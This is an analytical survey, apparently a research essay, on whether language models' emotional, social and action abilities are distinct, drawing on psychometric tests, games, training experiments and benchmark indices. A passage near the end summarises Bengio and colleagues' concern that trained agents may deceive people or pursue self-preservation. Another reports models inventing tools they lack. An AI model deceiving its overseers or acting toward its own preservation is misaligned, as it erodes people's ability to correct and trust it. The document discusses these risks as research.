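| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions a character feels | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | What someone in a distressing situation should do | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when upset at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What to do about another person's emotion at work | 45% | 75% |

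The models averaged 81 percent and the people 56 percent. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76 percent. Newer models have long since replaced all six, so these figures are a lower bound on what models can do on such tests.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the lead. The questions for STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online and may have been in the models' training data. But the GECo Regulation questions are under copyright, and the models' lead there was 30 points, more than on any of those three. The scoring may have helped the models more. Experts or psychological theories determined the right answers, which gives a model trained on those theories an advantage over a student who has learned only from dealing with other people.

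Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests. They gave the old and new versions to 467 people, with a different group for each test. Overall, the two versions were equally difficult. However, the new STEM was much too easy (people scored 93 percent, against 69 on the old one), and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original. Raters found that 88 percent of the new scenarios were not very similar to any of the originals, so the model did more than paraphrase.

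The same 467 people took a vocabulary test, which allows a rough comparison with Paech's result. The original emotional tests had an average correlation of 0.24 with vocabulary and 0.32 with another emotional intelligence test. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this small difference is only a slight sign of a distinct ability. The correlations are low partly because the tests are short and inconsistent. The brief STEU has an estimated reliability of 0.41 and the vocabulary test 0.80, so their observed correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 0.65 between the underlying abilities. That is still far below the 0.97 that Paech found between emotional questions and a knowledge exam in models.

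### Social skill or knowledge about people?

One GECo Management question describes a colleague who has just lost his job. He starts crying while telling you that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening to him at the risk of arriving late and telling him that the meeting is extremely important. A model that chooses well has shown it can apply knowledge about people when asked, but it hasn't had to notice that he is crying, decide what to say, or adjust if he says he would rather be alone.

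Of the two halves of social skill, the written tests cover much of reading people but almost none of responding to them. Schlegel and colleagues are careful to claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how to regulate them. But they also suggest that such systems can apply this knowledge at full strength in every interaction, unlike people, who get tired or distracted. Their study can't show this because it contains no interactions.

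In the table, the models led people by 18 points on the two tests of identifying what somebody feels, and by 26 to 30 points on the three tests of deciding what to do or think about it. If models fail in real conversations, a lack of good advice is unlikely to be the reason.

Even reading people, one half of social skill, is hard to test with questions. Psychologists test theory of mind in children with a story about Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look. Models passed tests of this kind early on, but van Duijn and colleagues note that the stories and their answers are all over the internet. Small changes that reverse the right answer, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply reduced models' scores. Newer tests use fresh stories, and GPT-4o scored only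 slightly above chance on *ExploreToM*, which searches for difficult ones.

Thorndike's three requirements show how much the available tests leave out.

| Test | Someone to respond to | Time to adapt | Face or voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench, 2023 | No | No | No |
| The five tests of Schlegel and colleagues | No | No | No |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Mostly scripted | Three turns | No |
| MoMentS (questions about short films) | No | No | Yes |
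| Repeated games with a partner | Yes | Yes | No |

Adding pictures and sound doesn't seem to be enough. van Duijn and colleagues report that models given video did only modestly better than models given a transcript, which suggests that they made little use of the visual information.

### Games with a partner

Games are an easy way to meet two of Thorndike's requirements, and researchers can score them without judging anyone's tone. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. They choose at the same time and get nothing unless they choose the same concert. People who play repeatedly usually end up taking turns.

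Van Duijn and colleagues recount that Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 chose its own favourite option in every round of a game instead of taking turns. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's moves, it could describe the alternating pattern, but it didn't use its prediction when it played.

Suppose, for illustration, that each player gets 10 points for meeting at their favourite concert, 7 for meeting at the other, and 0 for missing each other. Against a partner who alternates, a player who alternates in step averages 8.5 points a round, while a player who always picks their favourite averages 5. Always picking the favourite would earn 10 points a round against a partner who gives in, but it is a mistake against one who alternates, and GPT-4 had the information it needed to identify that mistake.

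Akata and colleagues then told the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Coordination improved significantly, and human partners became more likely to believe they were playing with a person. GPT-4 evidently had the knowledge and the ability to make the right move, and needed only a prompt to connect them. The rebooking example pointed to the same weakness, but with a website instead of a partner. This is some evidence that acting in different environments has a common element.

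Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another player *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that player *functional* theory of mind. In their example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays rock. A person who notices this will predict rock and play paper, but a model may predict rock and then play scissors. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of theory of mind measure only prediction, and that people who have one of these abilities usually have the other.

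If they are right, a psychologist can learn something about people's conduct from their written answers, but can't assume the same of a model that takes the same test. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because what people can do with emotions at their best often differs from what they usually do, as Schlegel and colleagues point out.

Games have their own weakness as tests of social skill, because a player's score depends on its disposition as well as its skill. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In repeated games, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more forgiving than people, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. A forgiving model might have read its opponent well, or it might just tend to be agreeable. GPT-3.5 also played quite differently when the prompt described a casual friendship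 than when it described a diplomatic relation, even with the same rewards.

Interactive tests suggest that social skill is distinct from general ability. In Decrypto, a word-guessing game, a model must judge what its partner will understand. Models did worse at it than people and a simple program that compares word meanings. Models that reason at length before answering did worse than older ones that don't. On written theory-of-mind questions, Gong and colleagues found that making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer could lower their accuracy. Longer reasoning usually improves mathematics scores, so this result counts against the idea that a single ability underlies both skills.

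Comparing models of different sizes also hints that social skill is partly separate from general ability. On EgoSocialArena, which combines questions with games, Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about equally well, although the larger model generally knows far more. This is only one pair of models from one family. All the systems tested were at least 11 percent behind people, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which led the others mainly because of its logical and mathematical reasoning. That lead suggests that social skill does depend partly on general ability.

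Most of these games used older models with scripted prompts and no tools. They show that a model's skill at prediction can differ from its skill at adaptation, but not how often this happens in today's agents.

### Customers, clerks and donors

Negotiation and customer service mix social skill with action even more thoroughly. GTBench, a set of ten games, includes a negotiation and a blind auction. Models competed well in its games of chance but failed in games with no hidden moves or randomness, such as Connect-4. In bargaining, a player has to guess what the other side wants and change its offer after each reply. A single score can't show which of these the player did badly.

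Benchmarks with simulated customers can have the opposite problem, because they may contain a lot of conversation but measure very little social skill. In the banking study by Guo and colleagues, agents talked to customers throughout, but the reward depended on the bank's records. None of the seven operation scores covered whether the customer felt well treated, so an agent could be curt with everyone and still get full marks. The same problem might explain why, in the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, τ-bench, where agents talk to users, had almost the same loading on the general factor as Terminal-Bench, where they type commands.

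Persuasion is easier to separate into its components. Suppose a model asks strangers to donate to a charity. It needs good arguments, which are knowledge, and it needs to detect which ones are working, which is social skill exercised through action. A researcher could have the model talk to one group and send another group a fixed letter that the model wrote in advance and that takes as long to read as the conversations last. If the conversations raise $8 per person and the letters raise $6, at most $2 comes from adapting to the listener, although without the letters the researcher might have credited the full $8 to social skill.

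### Two labels for one conversation

One conversation can involve both social skill and action, as with the airline clerk in the rebooking example. Thorndike's scheme offers a way to organize this overlap by separating whether a model deals with people or programs from whether it answers questions or acts.

| | Answer questions | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Name the cause of an error | Repair the program |
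| People | Say what would calm an angry customer | Calm her in conversation |

EQ, in its usual sense, covers the bottom row, and AQ covers the right-hand column. Both include the conversation with the customer. Scores from many models could show whether the distinction between the rows or the one between the columns matters more.

Suppose every pair of these four tests would correlate at 0.60 if they measured only general ability. A separate social skill would raise the correlation between tests with the same subject and lower it between tests with different subjects. A separate ability to act would raise the correlation between two answering tests or two acting tests, and lower it between an answering test and an acting test. If each effect is 0.10, the correlations would look like this.

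| What the two tests have in common | Only social skill is separate | Only action is separate | Both are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or programs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Answering or acting | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Several studies cover part of the comparison between knowledge, action and social skill. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes EIBENCH, which combines 88 sets of emotional tasks with tests of world knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. EIBENCH therefore covers knowledge and much of social skill, but not action in an environment. The banking study scores 15 models on knowledge and action but not on social skill. Maimon and colleagues found a social factor using tasks that did not involve action.

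A study of all three abilities would have to run the same models on all four cells, with several tests in each. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.70 from one of 0.50 would take about 80 models, by a rough calculation that treats the correlations as independent. It would take fewer if averages over several tests are steadier than single scores. Each model should use the same harness for talking to a customer as for repairing a program. Otherwise, a harness's poor handling of long conversations would be mistaken for the model's lack of social skill.

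The researcher should also save a copy of each conversation at several points and, in the copy, ask the model what the customer feels and will probably do next. Comparing that answer with the model's next move in the original conversation would show whether the model misread the customer or read the customer correctly but failed to use that reading. The question belongs in a copy because asking it could change the model's next move. GPT-4 played differently when Akata and colleagues made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

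The customer's replies have to depend on how the model treats her, and a language model playing the customer may keep talking after rudeness that would make a real customer hang up. A smaller sample of conversations with real people would show whether this happens. If the models rank differently with real customers, the simulated test measures skill with simulated customers rather than real people.

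## Train one ability and measure the others

Scores from finished models can't show whether training one ability changes another, because developers may have worked to improve both. A researcher can find out by training copies of one model differently and giving them all the same tests.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists learn how the mind is organised partly from patients with brain damage. If a patient speaks haltingly but understands others well, speaking and understanding may be separate abilities, or speaking may just be harder, so that mild damage affects it first. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little would rule out the explanation that speaking is just harder. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for this pattern in 1955.

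The equivalent experiment for AI trains one copy of a model on browser tasks and another on exam questions. The result is a double dissociation if the first copy improves only at acting and the second only at answering. Either result alone would be weak evidence. For example, if browser training raises an action score from 20 to 35 but leaves an exam score at 84, the exam score may have been unable to rise because the remaining questions are faulty or far too hard. Training the second copy on exam questions tests whether that score can rise.

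| | Knowledge training leaves action unchanged | Knowledge training improves action |
|---|---|---|
| Action training leaves knowledge unchanged | Double dissociation: each ability can grow without the other | Acting depends on knowledge but also needs something of its own |
| Action training improves knowledge | Practice at acting teaches things that help with answering, but not the reverse | The two are one ability or have important parts in common |

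A double dissociation shows only that the two kinds of training teach different things. Before calling the result evidence of a general ability to act, a researcher should check that the copy trained in a browser also got better at working in a terminal. The two copies should also receive similar amounts of training, since a small amount of any training may leave other scores unchanged.

### The deep and contingent worlds

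Epoch AI describes two possible reasons a single component dominates its benchmark data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, and developers improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

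Training has produced both narrow and broad abilities in AI systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from loosely selected web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Training experiments should distinguish the deep world from the contingent world better than benchmark scores, which look much the same in both. In the deep world, any effective training would improve both knowledge and action, while in the contingent world each kind of training would improve only its target. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude pattern in its data, but adds that the spending is also compatible with good transfer from one task to another.

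Published training recipes are ambiguous in the same way. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how the developers trained separate expert models for science and mathematics, for code, and for agentic tasks, then merged them into one. A developer in the contingent world would have to work like this, but a developer in the deep world might also do so for convenience, to give each subject its own training settings.

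The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the contingent world, models can keep improving at everything, but only while developers can pay for each improvement separately.

### A small model trained on agents' work

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a model that seems better at acting than at answering questions. It has 1.96 billion parameters, which is very few for a language model. Tencent trained it from scratch on about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 200 billion of these came from synthetic records of agents solving mathematics problems, writing programs, researching on the web and using tools. Tencent concentrated these records in the last of four training stages, where they made up about 60 percent of the data.

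The table compares the finished model with three others, including one twice its size. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 1.7B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B | Youtu-LLM 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.9 | 53.0 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9 | 43.8 | 55.2 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 34.2 | 64.2 | 49.8 |
| GAIA (browsing and tools) | 11.4 | 11.7 | 25.5 | 33.9 |
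| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| τ²-bench (tools and conversation) | 2.6 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 55.5 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Youtu-LLM does worse than Qwen3 4B on all three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but better on three of the four agentic tests. It also leads on two agentic tests that are not in the table. If a single ability determined these scores, the same model should have led on nearly all the tests.

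However, the two models come from different companies, which used different designs, data and final training. The settings also differed between tests. Every model could reason at length before answering the knowledge questions, but this mode was switched off for SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, which may have hurt Qwen3 4B more. On GAIA, where every model could reason at length, Youtu-LLM still led by 8.4 points.

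The developers also made a version without the agentic stage and gave both versions the same final training. The agentic stage raised the GAIA score from 31.1 to 33.9, SWE-bench Verified from 12.4 to 17.7 and τ²-bench from 12.5 to 15.0, but lowered BFCL v3 from 59.3 to 58.0. The stage therefore accounts for only a third of Youtu-LLM's lead over Qwen3 4B on GAIA and less than half of its lead on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rest may come from the final training, which included agents' records for both versions.

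This comparison is a proper intervention, but it covers only agentic benchmarks, so it can't show whether knowledge stayed the same. The version with the agentic stage also appears to have been trained on 340 billion more tokens. To test for a dissociation, the developers would need to train the other version on an extra 340 billion tokens of ordinary text and give both versions knowledge tests.

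### Five specialists from one model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, came closer to the ideal design. They trained five copies of a model, one each for mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and agentic tool use, and then did the same with a second model. Each copy learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each attempt.

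The advantage of attempt *j* is *A*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ − *r̄*, where *r*ⱼ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward of all attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25.

All the specialists improved in their own subject. The table shows one test for each of three specialists.

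| Training | Test | Qwen3-4B before and after | Qwen3-8B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 | 53.1 → 58.4 | 14.6 → 39.9 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 57.2 → 62.2 | 46.0 → 52.5 |
| Tool use | BFCL v3 | 63.9 → 72.2 | 58.6 → 64.9 |

Training in mathematics also raised the science score by about 5 points, almost as much as training in science did. Training in tool use raised the tool-use score by 6 to 8 points but changed the mathematics, science and programming scores by no more than 2.0 points. Since other training could raise those scores, this is good evidence for one half of a double dissociation.

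It is less certain that reasoning training does little for tool use. Wu and colleagues imply this when they describe tool use as nearly orthogonal to the other subjects, but their limit of 2.0 points applies only to the effects of tool-use and instruction training on the three reasoning subjects. Other training did clearly affect tool use in one case. Training the 4B model to follow instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points.

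They found the same grouping in the models' parameters. Subtracting the original model's parameters from a specialist's gives a list of changes called a task vector. The cosine similarity of two task vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a middle layer, the similarity was 0.022 to 0.051 for mathematics and science, and at most 0.0023 in absolute value for any pair that included tool use.

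These figures are weaker evidence than the scores. Even the changes for mathematics and science had a similarity of only 0.051, an angle of about 87 degrees, yet training on each subject helped with the other. An angle slightly closer to 90 degrees therefore can't prove that two abilities are independent.

The study has other limitations. The tool-use specialists had 10,229 training examples, all from simulated office work, while the mathematics specialists had 38,131. The study also used only one test of tool use, which can't show whether the specialists got better at acting in general. The researchers tested factual recall only in models that combined all five subjects. None did worse than the original 4B model, so tool-use training doesn't have to reduce a model's factual knowledge.

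The results partly match each of Epoch's two worlds. Mathematics, science and programming improved together, as they would in a deep world, but tool use mostly needed its own training, as it would in a contingent one.

Training may also make an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one. In mathematics, the combined 4B models beat the original when each had one attempt per problem, but not when each had 32. The original could already solve as many problems, but less reliably. Training on agents' records seems to have done more for Youtu-LLM. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with this agentic stage led the version without it by 5.3 points with one attempt and by 7.2 with eight, so extra attempts didn't make up for the missing training.

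### A dissociation without any acting

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports before-and-after scores that look like a clear double dissociation. The developers trained three models in a series of stages, including one for mathematics and a later one for software repair. The table shows how many points each of these two stages added or removed.

| Model | Stage | MMLU | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
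|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons first | Mathematics | 0.0 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| 8B, always reasons first | Software repair | −0.3 | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| 8B, can answer directly | Mathematics | 0.0 | +6.7 | +2.3 |
| 8B, can answer directly | Software repair | 0.0 | −0.4 | +5.6 |
| 14B, always reasons first | Mathematics | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 14B, always reasons first | Software repair | 0.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 |

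In the first model, mathematics training raised the mathematics score and left software repair unchanged, and software training did the reverse. The other two models also improved slightly at software repair during the mathematics stage. The developers attribute most of the small changes on other tests to chance and to the choice of which saved version to test.

But the software stage didn't teach the model to act. The model read a description of a bug and the relevant files, then wrote a fix. The reward depended on how closely the fix matched a human programmer's, and another language model judged whether the two were equivalent. The training never ran the program, so the model had no results to adjust to. The test used a fixed procedure that found the relevant files, obtained a fix and checked it, so the model didn't decide what to do next.

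By the definition of action capability used here, this result is mostly about knowledge. It separates mathematics from correcting programs, and a model can do both when asked. Similar results for tool use might likewise show only that practicing a narrow task mainly improves that task. The same benchmark can test acting in one harness and answering in another, so we can't tell from its name alone which ability improved.

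The order of training also matters. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B received reinforcement learning only on solving software issues, and it improved on all five other tests in the comparison, including MATH and MMLU. The *Nemotron-Cascade* models had trained on mathematics and competitive programming before the software stage, whereas Llama 3.3 had no comparable reasoning training. If software repair and mathematics depend on a common ability, training either one will improve both until that ability has little room left to grow. After that, the same training can appear to affect only one of them.

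Later training stages can also reduce earlier gains. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an added stage that combines the skills of specialised models to limit this loss.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Training a model to act can affect its knowledge in opposite ways, depending on the method. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One copy learned by imitating recorded actions, and its score on GPQA Diamond fell by 6.91 points. Another was trained with reinforcement learning to reason critically about actions. It had the highest average of the models tested, with 53.37 percent on GPQA Diamond and 87.73 percent on MATH-500, although this training included no science or mathematics problems.

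*SWE-RL* shows the same contrast. A copy of Llama 3.3 trained on fixed examples got worse at some other tasks, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved. A likely reason is that imitating examples pushes a model towards their wording and habits, whereas reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what the model already tends to write.

Training can also raise a model's scores on reasoning while lowering its scores on factual knowledge. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on different collections of agents' records. Most collections improved scores on tests that emphasise reasoning, such as the school arithmetic of GSM8K, but all of them lowered scores on the knowledge test MMLU and on a test of common sense. The arithmetic gains could partly come from the base model learning how to present an answer,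 rather than from better reasoning.

Learning to act appears to improve knowledge if the only test is arithmetic, but to reduce it if the only test is MMLU. The two-by-two table therefore has no single result for "action training". A fair comparison has to keep the training method the same and measure factual recall separately from reasoning.

### Learning when not to act

Training can improve one part of acting and damage another. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise that they lack the tool they need. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that nobody could answer without them, such as a question about the current time in a particular village. They then withheld the tool, so the correct reply was that the model couldn't help. They counted a "tool hallucination" if the model invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

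They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to reason and then use tools. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use over several turns (BFCL) | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| Following simple instructions (IFEval) | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| Following complex instructions (ComplexBench) | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Hallucination with no tool available | 34.8 | 90.2 |
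| Hallucination with only an irrelevant tool | 54.7 | 100.0 |

The model became much better at using tools and much worse at noticing when it had no suitable one. It also became slightly worse at following instructions, but not by enough to explain this change. A benchmark that supplied the right tool for every task would have shown only the improvement.

Yin and colleagues repeated the training on the same data without the reasoning step. Hallucination with no tool available then rose only to 41.4 percent, so they associate the increase mainly with reasoning. But the model trained without reasoning also learned less. Its final reward was 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the model that reasoned and 0.22 before training. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore come from how much each model learned rather than from reasoning.

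Training the model only on school arithmetic, without tools, also increased both kinds of hallucination. Knowledge training can therefore make a model worse at acting, and a test that measures only successful tool use may miss the change.

It isn't clear whether the trained model had lost an ability or gained a bad habit. Other evidence suggests that training can improve restraint. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that ordinary agentic training made models call tools unnecessarily. The researchers had a model attempt each question both with and without tools, then used the results to teach it how many calls the question required. Compared with ordinary agentic training, this method cut tool calls by 18 percent and raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points on seven question-answering benchmarks.

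### Does practice in one environment help in another?

If training an agent in one environment makes it better in others, acting has a general part.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studies how well reinforcement learning in one environment carries over to environments the agent has never seen. This depended on how much information each state in the training environment contained and how much planning the tasks required. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw consistently improved its performance in new environments. An agent trained only on descriptions without such material may not learn to pick out the relevant information.

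*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that tool use learned in one subject helped with reasoning tasks in others. If the model could still use its tools in the new subjects, the result shows that skill with tools carries over, not that the model's knowledge increased.

Different training records can also improve different parts of acting, which favours the compound view. On a set of web research questions, adding research records to Youtu-LLM's training raised its score for action steps from 33.9 to 41.5 percent. Its planning score rose sharply, to 65.3 percent, only after the developers added records from other fields.

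### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world but not act in it, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that agents trained by current methods may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail against other AI agents.

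The proposal assumes only that understanding can grow without agency, not that a system could learn to act without understanding. Because it is a design proposal, it isn't evidence that developers can separate understanding from agency.

One reply is that a harness can turn a good predictor into an agent. Suppose someone wants a refund for a broken kettle. A simple harness lists three options: email the shop, call the bank, or wait. It queries the predictor for the chance of a refund within a month under each option, and the predictor estimates 60, 30 and 10 percent. The harness emails the shop, adds the shop's reply to its record and queries the predictor again. The predictor has only estimated probabilities, but the whole system has chosen a series of actions towards a goal and adjusted to their results.

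Cheng and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by using a probe's prediction to decide whether Qwen3-8B should use a calculator, which greatly reduced the model's errors. Longer tasks are harder because the program has to generate good options and the predictor has to stay accurate in situations that earlier choices created. With 50 options at each of 20 steps, the predictor would also have to make 1,000 predictions, which a computer could manage.

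The reply doesn't refute the safety argument. A predictor with no goals of its own may still be safer than an agent that has them, even if someone can give it a goal from outside. But its safety would then depend partly on who controls the harness.

The reply also suggests a test of AQ. A researcher could put a strong predictor in a loop like this and compare it with a copy that had been given action training, with the same tools and memory for both. If the trained copy finished no more tasks, knowledge and a simple loop would be enough to explain its success. If it finished many more, the researcher could check whether the advantage carried over to environments it had never trained in.

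## Decide whether the label explains or only describes

"AQ" could be a useful label even if acting isn't a distinct ability, just as "the cost of living" is a useful summary of many separate prices. The label explains the scores if it refers to something that causes them, but only describes them if it refers to their total.

### Causes and totals

A patient has a headache, aching joints and a high temperature. A doctor who diagnoses influenza has found a cause of all the symptoms, and expects them all to ease when the infection clears. A consumer price index, by contrast, combines the prices of bread, rent, fuel and so on, weighted by how much households spend on each. If bread takes up 2 percent of spending and its price rises by 10 percent, the index rises by 0.2 percent even if no other price changes.

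Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call a quantity like the infection a reflective construct because the scores reflect it, and one like the price index a formative construct because its components form it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats capabilities as reflective. Nobody can measure them directly, the way we measure height, but they leave a shared signal in several tests.

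A reflective construct *η* produces each score as *x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ, where *λ*ᵢ is the test's loading and *ε*ᵢ is everything specific to that test. A formative construct is *C* = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where someone chooses the weights *w*ᵢ. Suppose AQ covers browser, terminal and desktop tests, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 if AQ causes the scores and equal weights if AQ is their total.

| What happens | If AQ is a cause | If AQ is a total |
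|---|---|---|
| Training raises AQ itself by 1 | The scores rise by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | Impossible, except by raising some of the scores |
| Training teaches only the browser test's website, raising that score by 0.9 | AQ and the other scores stay the same | AQ rises by 0.3 and the other scores stay the same |
| The researcher drops the desktop test | AQ means the same but is harder to measure | AQ now means something else |

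If training on one kind of action improves only the test for that kind, the tests may still share a common cause that the training didn't affect. But if the same happened with many kinds of action training, there would be little reason to believe in a common cause.

The training results described earlier are mixed. In Youtu-LLM, different training records improved different parts of acting, as we would expect if the ability to act were just the total of separate skills. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that training agents amid irrelevant material helped them in unfamiliar environments, which fits better with a common cause behind those skills.

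Even if the scores have a common cause, AQ might not be the right name for it. If better note-taking raised all three scores in the example, the cause would be memory, and a developer who called it AQ would know less about how to improve the model. Where irrelevant material is the problem, the cause may be attention. AQ explains something only if the scores still rise together after researchers account for causes that already have names, such as memory and attention. Until someone shows that, it is safer to treat AQ as a total of the scores.

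### Did the labels follow the products?

A harsher criticism is that the three labels only name successive generations of products: chatbots that recalled facts, then assistants that spoke fluently, then agents. The products' dates partly fit this order.

| Date | Event | Fits the order? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which answers in text | Yes |
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services | No, tools came before fluent voice |
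| May 2023 | Inflection, a company Suleyman co-founded, releases Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and supportive | No, Pi offered "EQ" a year before the voice wave |
| April 2024 | Suleyman uses all three labels in his TED talk | No, the label AQ came before the main wave of agents |
| May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o in spoken conversation | Yes |
| October 2024 | Anthropic lets developers try a version of Claude that operates a computer | Yes |
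| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a browser | Yes |

The date of the April 2024 talk is the hardest for the critic to explain, because the products that the critic says AQ names were not yet on sale. But AQ could still have been a name for products that companies planned to sell, and Suleyman was running a division that builds them.

If AQ is only a product category, its contents should change as products change. The version history in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, provides some evidence of this. The company added two agentic tests to its Intelligence Index in September 2025 and created an "Agents" category in January 2026. By June it had replaced both tests, and in October it renamed the category "Knowledge Work". But anyone measuring a growing ability also has to replace tests that have become too easy, and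 one of the two replacements was a newer version of the terminal test it replaced.

The origin of a label doesn't settle whether the ability is real. People didn't need a term for typing speed until there were typewriters to sell, but they do differ in how fast they type. A label can also be useful without naming a cause. A buyer may want to know which model finishes more office work, a forecaster how quickly agents are improving, and a regulator when agents have passed some threshold. All three can use a total score if its components suit their purpose.

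### A buyer's index of agents' work

In September 2026, the Agents category accounted for 30 percent of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis built it from three tests.

| Test | What the agent does | Share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces reports and other files for simulated business projects that last several weeks | 50% |
| GDPval-AA | Produces files for realistic professional tasks | 33% |
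| AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across simulated business applications | 17% |

A weighted average lets a gain on one test make up for a loss on another. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 200 Elo points equals 10 points out of 100 and, at a weight of 15 percent, adds 1.5 points to the index. AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5 percent, so a model would have to gain 30 points on it to add as much. This ratio depends on the weights and the Elo conversion, both of which Artificial Analysis chose.

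When this version of the index appeared, the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied at 53 overall. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, and Astra on AutomationBench-AA, where it scored 68.5 percent. That score includes credit for partly finished workflows, unless the agent breaks a rule. Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 percent of workflows, compared with 32.1 percent for Fable. These completion rates matter more to a buyer who can't check the agent's work.

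The index has since changed again. The Knowledge Work category still includes AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, but it also includes GDP.pdf, in which a model answers questions from long documents without using tools. Two terminal tests are under Coding and Science. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an index for coding agents but none for action in general.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a separate index for buyers in each profession, weighted by how often the profession's real tasks require each capability. "Agentic tool use", measured by AutomationBench-AA, counts for 35 percent of the strategy and operations index but only 5 percent of the legal one. A 10-point gain on that test alone would therefore raise a model's score by 3.5 points on the first index and 0.5 on the second. Such an index should predict success reasonably well in work with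 a similar mix of tasks, but it gives no reason to expect the same model to do well at, say, booking travel.

These totals are less useful to a regulator, because a score can change while the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 50 in September, after Artificial Analysis changed several tests and weights. A law that applied to every model above 55 would have covered Fable 5 in June but not in September. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to keep scores on the same scale over time.

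### A forecaster's measure of task length

METR's time horizon puts agents on a scale of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR then fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

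*p* = σ(*β*(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50 percent. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model completes about 86 percent of one-hour tasks and 14 percent of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.6 hours, so a model with an eight-hour 50% horizon is far from reliable on a full day's work.

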